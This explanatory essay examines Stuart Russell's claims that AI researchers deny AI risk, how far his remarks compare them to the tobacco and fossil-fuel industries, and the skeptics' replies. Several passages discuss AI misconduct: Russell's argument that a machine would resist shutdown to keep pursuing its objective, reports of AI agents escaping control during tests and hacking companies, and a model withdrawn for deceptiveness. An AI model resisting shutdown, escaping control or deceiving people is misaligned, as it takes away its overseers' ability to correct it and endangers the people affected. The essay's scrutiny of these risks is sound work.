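# Stuart Russell on the denial of AI risk, and the comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

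## What Russell wrote and said

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent advocate of AI safety research. He directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, according to his Bennett School of Public Policy biography. With Peter Norvig of Google he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Danny Fortson, who profiled Russell for The Times of London, calls the most widely used textbook in the industry. More than a thousand universities have taught from it. In a 2023 written statement to the US Senate, Russell described himself as first of all an AI researcher, with over forty years in the field.

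Russell also complains that many of his colleagues refuse to look squarely at the risks of their own work and give poor reasons for refusing. In a 2019 book, he compared the AI debate to the one over fossil fuels, in a passage that blames both sides. People often say he likened his colleagues to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which for years disputed the evidence that their products did harm, but no source in his own words has turned up for the tobacco comparison.

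### The worry about fixed objectives

Russell wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for general readers. On pages 9 to 11, he argues that engineers have always counted a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them. Russell calls this the standard model and thinks it is the field's basic mistake, because people are bad at stating what they want. He already sees the damage on social media, where simple programs designed to maximise clicks learned to make users more predictable, often by making them more extreme.

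The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. A superintelligence, a machine that makes decisions in the real world far better than humans do, could meet its objective in ways its designers never thought to rule out. In one of Russell's examples, which Fortson retells, a machine given the task of curing cancer reads the medical literature in hours and comes up with millions of untested compounds. It then gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

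Russell also does not expect people to be able to switch such a machine off. On page 161 he writes that it would foresee the attempt and take steps to prevent it, even without any wish to stay alive, because it would work out that it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. He had made a related point in the Lex Fridman Podcast's episode *Stuart Russell* (2018), an interview for a course at MIT. He said that a machine that took its objective as "gospel truth" would carry on even if people were jumping up and down and shouting that it was about to destroy the world. He proposes building machines that are unsure what people want, and that therefore ask permission, accept correction and let people turn them off.

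### What the tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did

The comparison with tobacco refers to a strategy that US cigarette companies adopted in December 1953. Executives of several companies met that month because they feared that the government might curb smoking in light of new scientific findings. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, they decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and "More research is needed" became the industry's refrain. The companies used the institutions of science to argue that the evidence was not yet strong enough to justify regulation.

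Other industries copied the tobacco companies. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the method from cigarettes to global warming, where some of the same scientists argued that the evidence was too uncertain to act on. Oil and coal companies helped fund that argument.

"Manufactured doubt" here means an industry's organised, funded effort to make established evidence of harm look unsettled. It is a more serious accusation than denial, because someone in denial may believe what he says and may say it without being paid. The cigarette executives had seen the findings and agreed on a plan for dealing with them. Whether Russell ever accused AI researchers of anything like that depends on his wording.

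### "A kind of denialism"

In the 2018 interview, Fridman asked Russell why most researchers who work closely with AI systems seem unconcerned about them. Russell answered that people tend to believe what they would like to be true. A few minutes later he discussed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that tracks the effects of AI on society. He described the project as "the serious establishment view". Its report had said that superhuman AI was probably not even possible, which Russell called a perfect example of "people in denial". He said AI researchers had spent the whole history of their field telling philosophers that machine intelligence was possible, and now some of them were saying the reverse. He compared this to the leaders of cancer biology announcing that a cure for cancer was not really possible.

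In that conversation, Russell drew a historical parallel with nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who talked of getting energy from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and then conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Frederick Soddy, who discovered isotopes, had already said in 1915 that a pound of atomic explosive would equal 150 tons of dynamite, which Russell considers about right. Russell thinks the physics establishment held that no such weapon could be built because it did not want the idea to be true. But unlike the cigarette companies, which disputed harm that doctors could already measure, Rutherford was not selling anything and was arguing about something that did not yet exist.

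*Human Compatible* follows the same sequence. Russell tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard, concludes that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity, and then writes on page 8 that within the AI community "a kind of denialism is emerging". He says some researchers even deny that AI can achieve its long-term goals. He compares them to a bus driver with all of humanity on board. The driver admits that he is driving as hard as he can toward a cliff, but asks the passengers to trust that the bus will run out of gas first.

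The image of the driver is a good guide to what Russell meant by denialism in 2019. The driver openly says he can see the cliff, and he keeps his foot on the accelerator. Russell objects to the reassurance, in which a researcher predicts that his own life's work will fail. Russell was cautious about dates himself, calling success in the next few years "quite unlikely" on the same page and asking only that people prepare for it.

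Russell's bus analogy changed as journalists picked it up. In Fortson's profile, published soon after the book, Russell says that "we" are all in a fast bus that no one plans to stop, and that it is going off the cliff. This version omits the driver and his excuse, and so loses the point about denial. The profile also says that AI denialists are themselves in denial, but that is Fortson's paraphrase, not a quotation from Russell.

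Russell devotes a full chapter to the subject, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", which starts on page 145. He uses "denial" for arguments that the risk does not exist and "deflection" for arguments that it may be real but nothing should be done about it. In October 2019 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an adaptation, worded slightly more sharply than the book, under the title *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Russell writes that, with so much at stake, a great deal of effort has gone into "various forms of denial", and that he has read or heard dozens of arguments that hardly merit refutation.

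### The fossil-fuel passage

A sentence on page 159 of *Human Compatible* comes closest to the statement popularly attributed to Russell. He first discusses *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which one party thinks machines pose almost no danger and the other wants to destroy them all. He then writes that the real disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified organisms and fossil fuels all "succumbed to tribalism", meaning that people put defending their side ahead of the question in dispute.

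The symptoms he describes on the pro-technology side are "denial and concealment of risks" and accusations that critics were Luddites, or haters of machines. People on the other side were convinced that the risks could not be overcome or the problems solved. He says both sides treated anyone who conceded a reasonable point as a traitor.

The passage gives some support to the claim that Russell compared AI researchers to the fossil-fuel industry. The word "concealment" implies that somebody knew what was being hidden. Five pages earlier, Russell also complained about defenders of AI who call its critics Luddites, so he clearly sees part of his own profession in the pro-technology camp. But the passage doesn't mention companies, money or a campaign. It names fossil fuels in the same sentence as two other technologies, and Russell notes that the dynamics and outcomes differed in each case.

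Of the three, Russell says most about genetically modified organisms. In 2016, advisers to David Cameron, then the British prime minister, invited him to Downing Street because they worried that the argument over AI was starting to resemble the one over modified crops, which in their view had led Europe to regulate too early and too tightly. Russell grants on page 160 that the worry had some validity. The story doesn't lend itself to comparing AI researchers with oil executives, since the advisers saw public alarm as the problem. Russell uses it to argue that concern about the risks of AI is not hostility to AI, and that researchers ought to "own the risks" and work to reduce them.

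Russell mentions climate change twice more in the chapter. On page 151 he uses it as an example of a distant danger that called for early action. On page 158 he lists "runaway global warming" with the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, as evidence against the psychologist Steven Pinker's confidence that a culture of safety will keep AI safe. Neither passage concerns what oil companies told the public.

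### Corporations as machines

Russell has criticised fossil-fuel companies more harshly while making a different point, about the danger of pursuing a fixed objective with too much certainty. In the 2018 interview with Fridman, he said some people argue that AI systems have already taken over the world and that we call them corporations. A corporation uses people as components, but it is in effect an algorithmic machine for maximising quarterly profit, an objective that does not match the wellbeing of the human race. He held corporations "primarily responsible for our inability to tackle climate change".

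Russell put this more sharply to John Thornhill of the Financial Times, whose column the NZ Herald reprinted. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he said. He argued that people had given it the fixed objective of maximising its profit and that it had won, having "outwitted the rest of the human race".

In this analogy, the fossil-fuel industry stands for the superintelligent machine, and everybody else stands for the people who gave it the wrong objective and can no longer stop it. AI researchers who play down risk do not appear in it. It could still be misread as a comparison between AI skeptics and oil companies, especially as the same column reports Russell's criticism of "denialism" in the AI industry. The analogy also does not work very well as an accusation. According to the World Socialist Movement's summary, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial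 Intelligence’*, Russell said in the first lecture that it was silly to blame corporations for behaving this way, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules", and that we should change them.

### The tobacco half

The book's chapter on the AI debate does not mention tobacco. The index has no entry for it either, but that is weak evidence, since the index also has none for fossil fuels. No remark by Russell about tobacco has surfaced in an interview, lecture or testimony. One may still exist, because he speaks publicly so often. In 2018 he told Fridman that he was getting a dozen invitations a day, and sometimes 25, to give talks or interviews or write articles, and he has continued to speak publicly since. It is safer not to attribute such a remark to him until someone finds one with a date and a place.

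Other people have made the comparison. In May 2023 the American journalist David Sirota published an article titled *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco* in his own newsletter and *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* in Jacobin. He relied on a 2020 study by researchers at the University of Toronto and Harvard, who argued that large technology companies use research money as cigarette makers once did, to find academics receptive to the industry's positions and then use them against legislation. The researchers found that 58 percent of the AI ethics faculty they examined looked to big technology companies for money. When they also counted past employment and funding during graduate school, they found that the companies had at some point paid 97 percent of the faculty whose funding sources were known. They added that such money can shape what academics study even when nobody intends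 to manipulate them, which makes their charge milder than Sirota's headlines.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, played only a small part in this comparison, though people sometimes credit him with it. He pointed Sirota to the study after Sirota interviewed him for a podcast. Sirota reports that Tegmark himself drew a comparison with *Don't Look Up*, a film in which experts praise the benefits of a comet that is about to hit the Earth.

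The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) also makes the tobacco parallel in *We've been here before!*, under a 1969 cigarette advertisement. She accuses AI companies of knowingly misleading the public to sell products. AlgorithmWatch mentions cigarette makers partly for contrast, because it thinks AI companies are using fear as a new strategy. All of these writers discuss companies and what those companies pay for, whereas Russell in 2019 mostly discussed scientists and their arguments.

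Russell's criticism has since shifted towards the companies. In September 2023 he proposed that governments set red lines for AI systems, such as a ban on copying themselves, and fine a developer 10 percent of its annual revenue for crossing one (Fortune, 2023). In January 2026, answering questions from members of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he leads, he said that technology companies publicly call for regulation while their lobbyists work to "eviscerate the European AI Act", according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). He compared AI companies with industries that must prove their products safe before selling them. Companies say they cannot comply with any limit on risk because they do not know how, and Russell replied that this argument would be poorly received for medicines, airplanes or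 nuclear power stations.

A month later, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he told the news agency AFP that it was a dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette" with everyone on earth (Fortune, 2026). Courthouse News's report of the interview adds that Russell said the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the dangers of superintelligent systems. This is closer to the tobacco story than anything he wrote in 2019, because the cigarette executives also knew what the findings were. But they used their knowledge to cast doubt on the evidence, while Russell's complaint about the AI executives is that they are caught in an "arms race" and will not stop unless governments make them.

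## The deflections Russell lists and the motives he alleges

Russell's charge is strongest when he criticizes his colleagues' arguments. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "extremely intelligent, competent AI scientists" had given a long list of reasons not to worry, and that his five-year-old could have seen through at least one of them. He infers that something other than evidence persuaded the scientists.

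In *Human Compatible*, Russell lists the denials and deflections, along with instant fixes such as switching the machine off or sealing it in a box. He allows that a reasonable objection might exist, but writes that he has yet to see one.

### The denials

The weakest arguments come from well-known AI researchers, whom Russell declines to name because he thinks they might want to take their words back. One argument is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Russell answers that arithmetic is not intelligence, and that skill at it does not equip a machine to take over anything. Another is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none ever will. Russell replies that there is a first time for everything. A third is that nobody worries about a black hole appearing next to the Earth. Russell answers that if most of the world's physicists were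 trying to make one there, people would ask them whether it was safe.

Leaving out the names is courteous, but it prevents readers from checking who made these arguments, or whether they made them in print or in passing at a conference. The list is good evidence that bad arguments were going around, but not of how many researchers relied on them.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, made a more serious argument. He wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people do. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow them to.

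The denial that bothers Russell most came from the One Hundred Year Study, or AI100, the Stanford project he had complained about to Fridman. In its first major report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the panel wrote that there was no "race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell believes this was the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He says the panel gave no argument, and he asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He makes his comparison with cancer research harsher in the book than in the interview by having the biologists announce that they had been fooling everyone all along.

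Russell reads a lot into one sentence. The panel wrote "probably", and it was contrasting real AI with the robots in films, a narrower subject than machines that make better decisions than people. Russell also quotes the panel as writing that AI was not an "imminent threat", an odd qualification if its members thought the threat impossible. But if he is right that they gave no reasons, he can still make the weaker complaint that a panel speaking for the field told the public not to expect such machines and did not explain why.

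The best-known version of the argument that it is too early to worry comes from Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning expert, who compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and later changed Mars to Alpha Centauri. Russell answers that the case for concern never depended on advanced AI arriving soon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made that case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), expressly declined to predict that it would. Russell adds that the right time to start also depends on how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong analogy, since nobody is seriously trying to move billions of people to Mars, while governments and companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI. A better analogy, he says, would be a plan to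 move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The asteroid comparison is weak in one respect, because astronomers can calculate an orbit and know what a collision would do. When Lex Fridman made a similar point on his podcast, Russell called it reasonable and agreed that AI was different in this respect. He was as cautious about dates there as he is in the book. He said that AI researchers' median estimate for superhuman AI was 40 to 50 years, that he expected it to take longer, and that it would need about half a dozen more breakthroughs.

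Ng's remark is less convincing now than when he made it. In late July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own agents had hacked other companies, as Futrelle (2026) recounts in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. None of these agents was a superintelligence, and the hacks were far less serious than human extinction. But keeping control of AI systems is now a practical problem for the companies that build them.

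Other defenders of AI attack the people who raise the question of risk. Popular Science ran an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, but AI Researchers Know Better". Russell notes that all four researchers it relied on had said in their interviews that the long-term safety of AI was important. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared people worried about AI to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. In 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI. Russell replies that the alarmists included the computing pioneer Alan Turing and the AI co-founder Marvin Minsky, and that nobody calls a nuclear engineer a Luddite for wanting to control a fission reaction.

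### The deflections

A common response to mentions of AI risk is that nobody could ever ban AI research. Russell objects that nobody has proposed a ban, just as a person who worries about containment at a nuclear plant is not trying to ban nuclear physics.

He also disputes the premise. In the early 1970s biologists began to worry about recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Meetings at Asilomar in California in 1973 and 1975 led first to a moratorium and then to safety rules that matched the precautions to the danger of each experiment. The scientists considered some experiments, including some with toxin genes, too hazardous to allow. The National Institutes of Health, which fund nearly all basic medical research in the United States, put the rules into effect through guidelines. Since 2000 those guidelines have also barred funding for germline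 alteration, changes to the human genome that later generations would inherit. More than fifty countries have since prohibited germline alteration by law.

Russell calls Asilomar's lesson for AI "mixed". Scientists held back from research with huge potential, and the work did not move underground or to countries without rules, as some had feared it would. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited human embryos, he met an international outcry. But germline alteration is easy to identify, requires special equipment and human subjects, and belongs to a branch of medicine that governments already regulate closely. None of that is true of general-purpose AI, and in 2019 Russell knew of no plausible rule that would curtail AI research. Asilomar is good evidence that research can be restrained, but it gives little idea of how to restrain AI research.

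Russell has since moved closer to wanting a ban. In October 2025 he signed a statement against building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an interview with Steven Bartlett on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he said he would press a button that paused AI progress for fifty years. In 2019 he had made fun of colleagues who took every mention of risk as a call for a ban. They misread his proposal at the time, but it was reasonable to wonder where his argument might lead.

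Whataboutery, or answering a point by raising a different one, usually takes the form of a question about AI's benefits. Etzioni wrote that gloomy predictions overlook AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell calls this "precisely backwards". He argues that nobody would build AI if it had no benefits, so there would be no danger, and that there will be no benefits if people fail to deal with the risks. His example is nuclear power. Since 1990, the world has commissioned new plants at about a tenth of the rate before the Chernobyl accident. This is a good reply to someone who treats any talk of risk as an attack on AI. It works less well in defence of a fifty-year pause, because a pause would also delay benefits such as safer cars.

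The most extreme deflection, in Russell's view, is telling people to keep quiet about the risks. AI100's panel warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, it would slow the technology down or drive it underground. Robert Atkinson, who directed the think tank behind the Luddite Award, argued similarly in a 2015 debate. Russell sums up their message, in his own words, as "Don't mention the risks; it would be bad for funding." This summary does not fit the panel very well, because in the passage he quotes, the panel worried that public fear would impede work on making AI safe. Russell still makes a good point in reply, which is that if nobody knew about the risks, nobody would pay for research into reducing them.

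In Steven Pinker's more optimistic version, the "culture of safety" in advanced societies will take care of any serious risk, and sounding the alarm is counterproductive. Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could go wrong. He compares Pinker to someone who sees a hit-and-run accident and says there is no need to call an ambulance, because somebody will call one.

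### Counterparts in the tobacco and fossil-fuel disputes

The counterparts in the middle column below are not Russell's, except where the last column shows that he drew a similar parallel.

| Argument about AI | Nearest tobacco or fossil-fuel counterpart | What Russell compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is impossible | Denying outright that a product does harm | Cancer biologists giving up on a cure; he also lists "denial" among the symptoms of tribalism over fossil fuels |
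| It is too early to worry | The cigarette companies' refrain, "More research is needed" | An asteroid, and climate change as a danger that called for early action |
| The critics are Luddites | Calling critics of oil and coal enemies of progress | The disputes over nuclear power, modified crops and fossil fuels |
| Nobody can control research | Arguing that one country's cuts are pointless while others burn coal | Recombinant DNA |
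| What about the benefits? | Arguing that limits on oil and coal would take away cheap energy | Nuclear power |
| It is better to keep quiet | A company hiding what it knows about its product | He lists "concealment of risks" among the symptoms of tribalism over fossil fuels |

The argument about timing looks most like the tobacco strategy, because both delay action without denying the danger. But the cigarette companies called for more research so that governments would wait, while Ng gave a reason to delay research on AI risk, which Russell wanted.

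### The motives he suspected in 2018 and 2019

Russell's main explanation is wishful belief, or motivated cognition. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it is unsettling to think your work might be the end of the human race, so you would rather "instantly deny it" and then find a reason. In the book he writes that a threat to their lifelong vocation can lead intelligent, thoughtful people to say regrettable things. This would explain the argument about calculators, since someone who starts from the conclusion may not look hard at the reasons for it.

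Russell also blames tribalism. He suspects that AI100's panel called superhuman AI impossible partly to be rid of what he calls the gorilla problem, and partly from an instinct to "circle the wagons" against attacks on AI. The gorilla problem is that gorillas now depend for their survival on a more intelligent species. In his IEEE Spectrum version, he left out the gorilla problem and called tribalism the main reason. He admits that calling superhuman AI impossible is a peculiar way to defend AI. He also attributes the accusations of Luddism to tribalism in defence of technological progress.

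Russell puts less emphasis on reputation and money. In the 2018 interview he said people were worried that AI might get "a bad name". He mentions funding when he summarizes what Atkinson and the panel were saying, but there he means money for research, not company profits. He comes closest to suspecting a commercial motive when he discusses David Kenny, then a vice president at IBM, who told the US Congress that the company's AI would augment human workers and not replace them. Russell writes that "a cynic might suggest" this was a public relations ploy, then credits the idea with moving the debate forward "a few inches".

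Russell also offered Fridman a more innocent explanation. He thinks success seemed so hard that AI researchers at first failed to ask what would happen if they achieved it.

Russell presents his account of AI100 as a suspicion, and his evidence for the other motives is also thin. He cites no letters, memos or surveys, and infers the motives from the weakness of the arguments. Russell knows that a bad motive would not make an argument wrong, since he objects when others attack the messenger. He mostly avoids that mistake by answering the arguments as well as explaining why people make them.

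The motives Russell alleged in 2018 and 2019 are psychological and social, and none requires a payment or a plan. They are hard to reconcile with manufactured doubt, because people engaged in motivated cognition fool themselves first.

### Greed, investors and the race

By 2025 Russell was talking mainly about companies, and his explanation had changed. He told The Diary Of A CEO that greed was driving the pursuit of a technology that could consume its makers. He puts the economic value of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as a human in every area, at 15 quadrillion dollars. He compares it to a magnet that pulls harder as the companies get closer. He said a chief executive who decided to stop would lose the job, because the investors had invested to get AGI.

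The executives he describes acknowledge the risk. Several of them signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war and pandemics. Russell said the head of one leading company, whom he did not name, had told him that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl was the best case, because governments would then regulate. But Russell allows for some self-deception, and doubts that the executives "feel it in their gut".

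Russell has also changed his cliff analogy. In the 2019 version, a bus driver heading for the cliff promised that the fuel would run out before they reached the edge. In the 2025 version, everyone is running towards a cliff they can see, and they all say they can't stop because they are in a race.

Two months later, in New Delhi, he sounded more sympathetic. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports his belief that each of the main chief executives "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally". In his view, competitors would overtake any company that stopped, and its investors would remove the chief executive. If he is right, the greed lies more with the investors than with the executives. The public has to take much of this on trust, because it rests partly on private conversations. Russell told Bartlett that he had not discussed the matter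 with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

Some of what Russell told The Diary Of A CEO goes well beyond his earlier charges. He described experts who dangle "$50 billion checks" in front of policymakers while dismissing talk of extinction as "fringe nonsense". The sum seems to be a figure of speech, since he named no such payment, but here he does connect money with the belittling of risk. He also said that accelerationists, a Silicon Valley group who want AGI as fast as possible, had paid for the US government's opposition to regulation. When he later described a deal with Donald Trump before the 2024 election, he added "as far as I can tell", and he offered no evidence for it in the interview. Even if the story is true, it describes people buying a policy, whereas the cigarette companies also tried to influence the science that policy was supposed to rest on.

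The charge of silence fits the companies less well now than it did in 2019. In September 2026, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations discussed calls for restraint from the heads of rival AI companies. According to the introduction to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. This is close to Russell's own view.

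Some critics now accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10 percent or higher. Denial was therefore not the majority view among those researchers in 2024, five years after Russell's book.

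A company can also stop on a small scale. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Scrapping one model is much easier than quitting the race, which he thinks no chief executive could do without losing the job.

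## What the skeptics answer

Few of the researchers Russell accuses of denial have replied to the accusation. They dispute the danger instead, and if they are right, disputing it is not denial. Pinker, Etzioni and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, have each argued with Russell directly, and several reviewers criticized *Human Compatible*. The writers who say that AI companies profit from talk of catastrophe mostly mean company executives and employees, not Russell.

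### Pinker's case

Pinker put his case to Russell on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (June 2020). He began by saying that in many discussions the word "superintelligence" could just as well be replaced with "magic". He said people imagine a machine that cures cancer or ends war in the Middle East without saying what that ability would consist of. He doubts that intelligence is a single power that increases from squirrels to people and could keep increasing.

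He also objected to stories in which a clever machine sets out to dominate people. He said that intelligence and dominance go together in humans because humans evolved by competing for resources and mates, and that a designed machine need not have that history. He added that a capable system doesn't have to put its own survival first, just as a honeybee doesn't when it stings to defend its colony and dies.

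More often the stories are about side effects, as with Russell's machine that gives everyone tumours to cure cancer. Pinker called these stories self-refuting. He argued that even a car, which is built to get people somewhere, also has brakes and a muffler, so a machine that chased one goal and ignored everything else would be stupid, and so would the engineers who put it in charge without testing it. He quoted Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is just called building bridges. Nature's reviewer had made much the same complaint about the examples in *Human Compatible*, writing, "One struggles to identify any intelligence here." Those examples include a household robot that roasts the cat for a hungry child.

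Russell answered that the number of goals does not matter. However many a designer lists, they amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the designer will have left something out. Nobody would think to mention the colour of the sky, yet people would be furious if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. On testing, he noted that Intel tried its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault in the chip's arithmetic. Russell made the stronger case in this exchange, since Pinker kept criticising single-goal machines after Russell had explained why more goals would not help.

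Pinker made a better point late in the conversation. He argued that the complexity that stops engineers from foreseeing every failure also makes superintelligence hard to achieve, because a machine would have to learn about the world through experiments in real time. Russell conceded that some of the powers people imagine such machines having are physically impossible. He said this did not rule out machines with global consequences, and offered the fossil-fuel industry as an example of a superintelligent entity that already exists. He credited that idea to the computer scientist Danny Hillis. Pinker had a "simpler explanation": people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Neither man brought up the industry's campaign to cast doubt on climate science, which is the part of its history needed to support a charge of manufactured doubt.

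Russell said that expecting to solve the control problem without mentioning it was "more like the culture of the communist party committee in Chernobyl", which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening. He did not compare this silence about AI risk to the behaviour of the tobacco or fossil fuel industries.

He also conceded that, as a forecast, he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because there would probably be early warnings and people would respond to them. In 2020, he and Pinker were therefore closer on the odds than the word "denial" suggests. They disagreed about whether describing the disaster in detail helps to prevent it. Pinker thought it could do harm, as he believes exaggerated fear of nuclear power and genetically modified crops has done.

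Later progress in AI has weakened part of Pinker's case. In the same conversation he said that deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, had in some ways "already hit the wall", and complained that digital assistants listed nearby McDonald's restaurants when he asked for anything else. Russell also expected progress to stall unless researchers brought back older ideas. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) compares similar doubts that Pinker expressed in later years with what happened. GPT-4 could do simple sums that GPT-3 could not, and an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander's argument needs only two premises: that each generation of models is more capable than the last, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop short of human ability.

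Pinker's distinction between ability and goals is stronger, because it does not depend on how able the machines become. Russell accepts it too. In his account, a machine does harm because somebody gave it an incomplete goal, not because it wants power.

Pinker now grants that AI's dangers are real in the subtitle of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but in the letter itself he calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". Two months later, he opened *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with a scenario that Alexander had co-written, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

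### LeCun and Etzioni

LeCun and Russell argued on Facebook in 2019 about whether machines would try to preserve themselves. Russell described a simple model in which a machine does best by disabling the person who might switch it off, even though nobody has given it emotions or a desire for power. Russell also told Pinker about an exchange in which LeCun saw no real risk, because only someone "extremely stupid" would give a powerful machine the wrong goal and then use it worldwide. By Russell's account, he asked about optimizing for clicks, and LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago. When Russell asked why, LeCun said it was the incorrect objective.

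This account comes from an opponent and is suspiciously neat. If it is accurate, it weakens LeCun's argument, because Facebook's engineers were not stupid and still did what he thought only stupid people would do. But Facebook also noticed the mistake and changed the objective, which is the kind of ordinary correction LeCun and Pinker rely on. So much depends on whether a machine would act to preserve itself, since engineers can repair a bad objective as long as the machine doesn't stop them.

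In 2016 Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, when they expected superintelligence. He published the results in MIT Technology Review. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

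Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so by Etzioni's reasoning he was unworried. They wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

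They were right about the poll, but its last figure raises another problem for Russell. A quarter of the fellows who replied thought superintelligence would never come, a belief he treats as the plainest case of denial. This was evidently a settled minority opinion among senior researchers, and the poll's single question cannot show whether they held it for good reasons or to spare their feelings.

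Etzioni's response was friendly. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that scientists should use data to assess statements about AI risk.

### The reviewers

The economist Robin Hanson thinks Russell understates what he is asking for. Russell ends his chapter on the AI debate with a passage from Alexander, in which skeptics and believers agree that a couple of bright people should start work on the problem. In his Overcoming Bias post *Russell’s Human Compatible*, Hanson objects that Russell asks for far more in the rest of the book. There, Russell wants the whole field to give up fixed objectives and build machines that work out what every human being wants. Hanson finds the case for "such a huge ask" nowhere near sufficient.

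Hanson also rejects the asteroid comparison, because nobody in 2020 knew how people would organize advanced AI. It might consist of many narrow services, each with limited reach. He compares Russell's warning to a warning about nuclear weapons given in 1500, when the sensible course would have been to build up general resources and wait to learn more. Engineers have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to keep it from failing.

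Hanson accepts that there may be a problem, so none of this is denial. He argues about when work on the problem becomes useful. Russell would call that deflection, but advice to wait can be correct, and Hanson gave reasons for it in 2020. The same advice justifies much less waiting in 2026, because companies now have concrete systems whose failures researchers can study.

Kanta Dihal, who led a Cambridge project on how people imagine AI, admired the clarity of Russell's book but disagreed with its priorities. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review for Physics Today, Dihal (2020) wished Russell had asked whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when existing AI already threatens the climate, physical safety and privacy. She agreed that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but stressed that it should be only a few.

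### Motives on both sides

Even if Russell is right that some of his colleagues dismiss the danger because they cannot bear to think about it, the danger might still be small. Explaining why people hold a belief is useful only once there is some other reason to think the belief false. Pinker, Hanson and Dihal all offer arguments, and whether those arguments are sound does not depend on the feelings of the people making them.

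Skeptics can also easily turn the method on the people who give the warnings. The political scientist David Karpf (2026) grants in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that AI researchers who predict doom mean what they say, but adds that this is no reason to believe them. He notes that practically the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalists, an intellectual movement with strong views about superintelligence. Alexander complained that Pinker had spread claims that people fear AI because they are male or lead unconventional lives. Pinker disputes the accusation and replies that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". That principle would also rule out most of what Russell says about wishful thinking.

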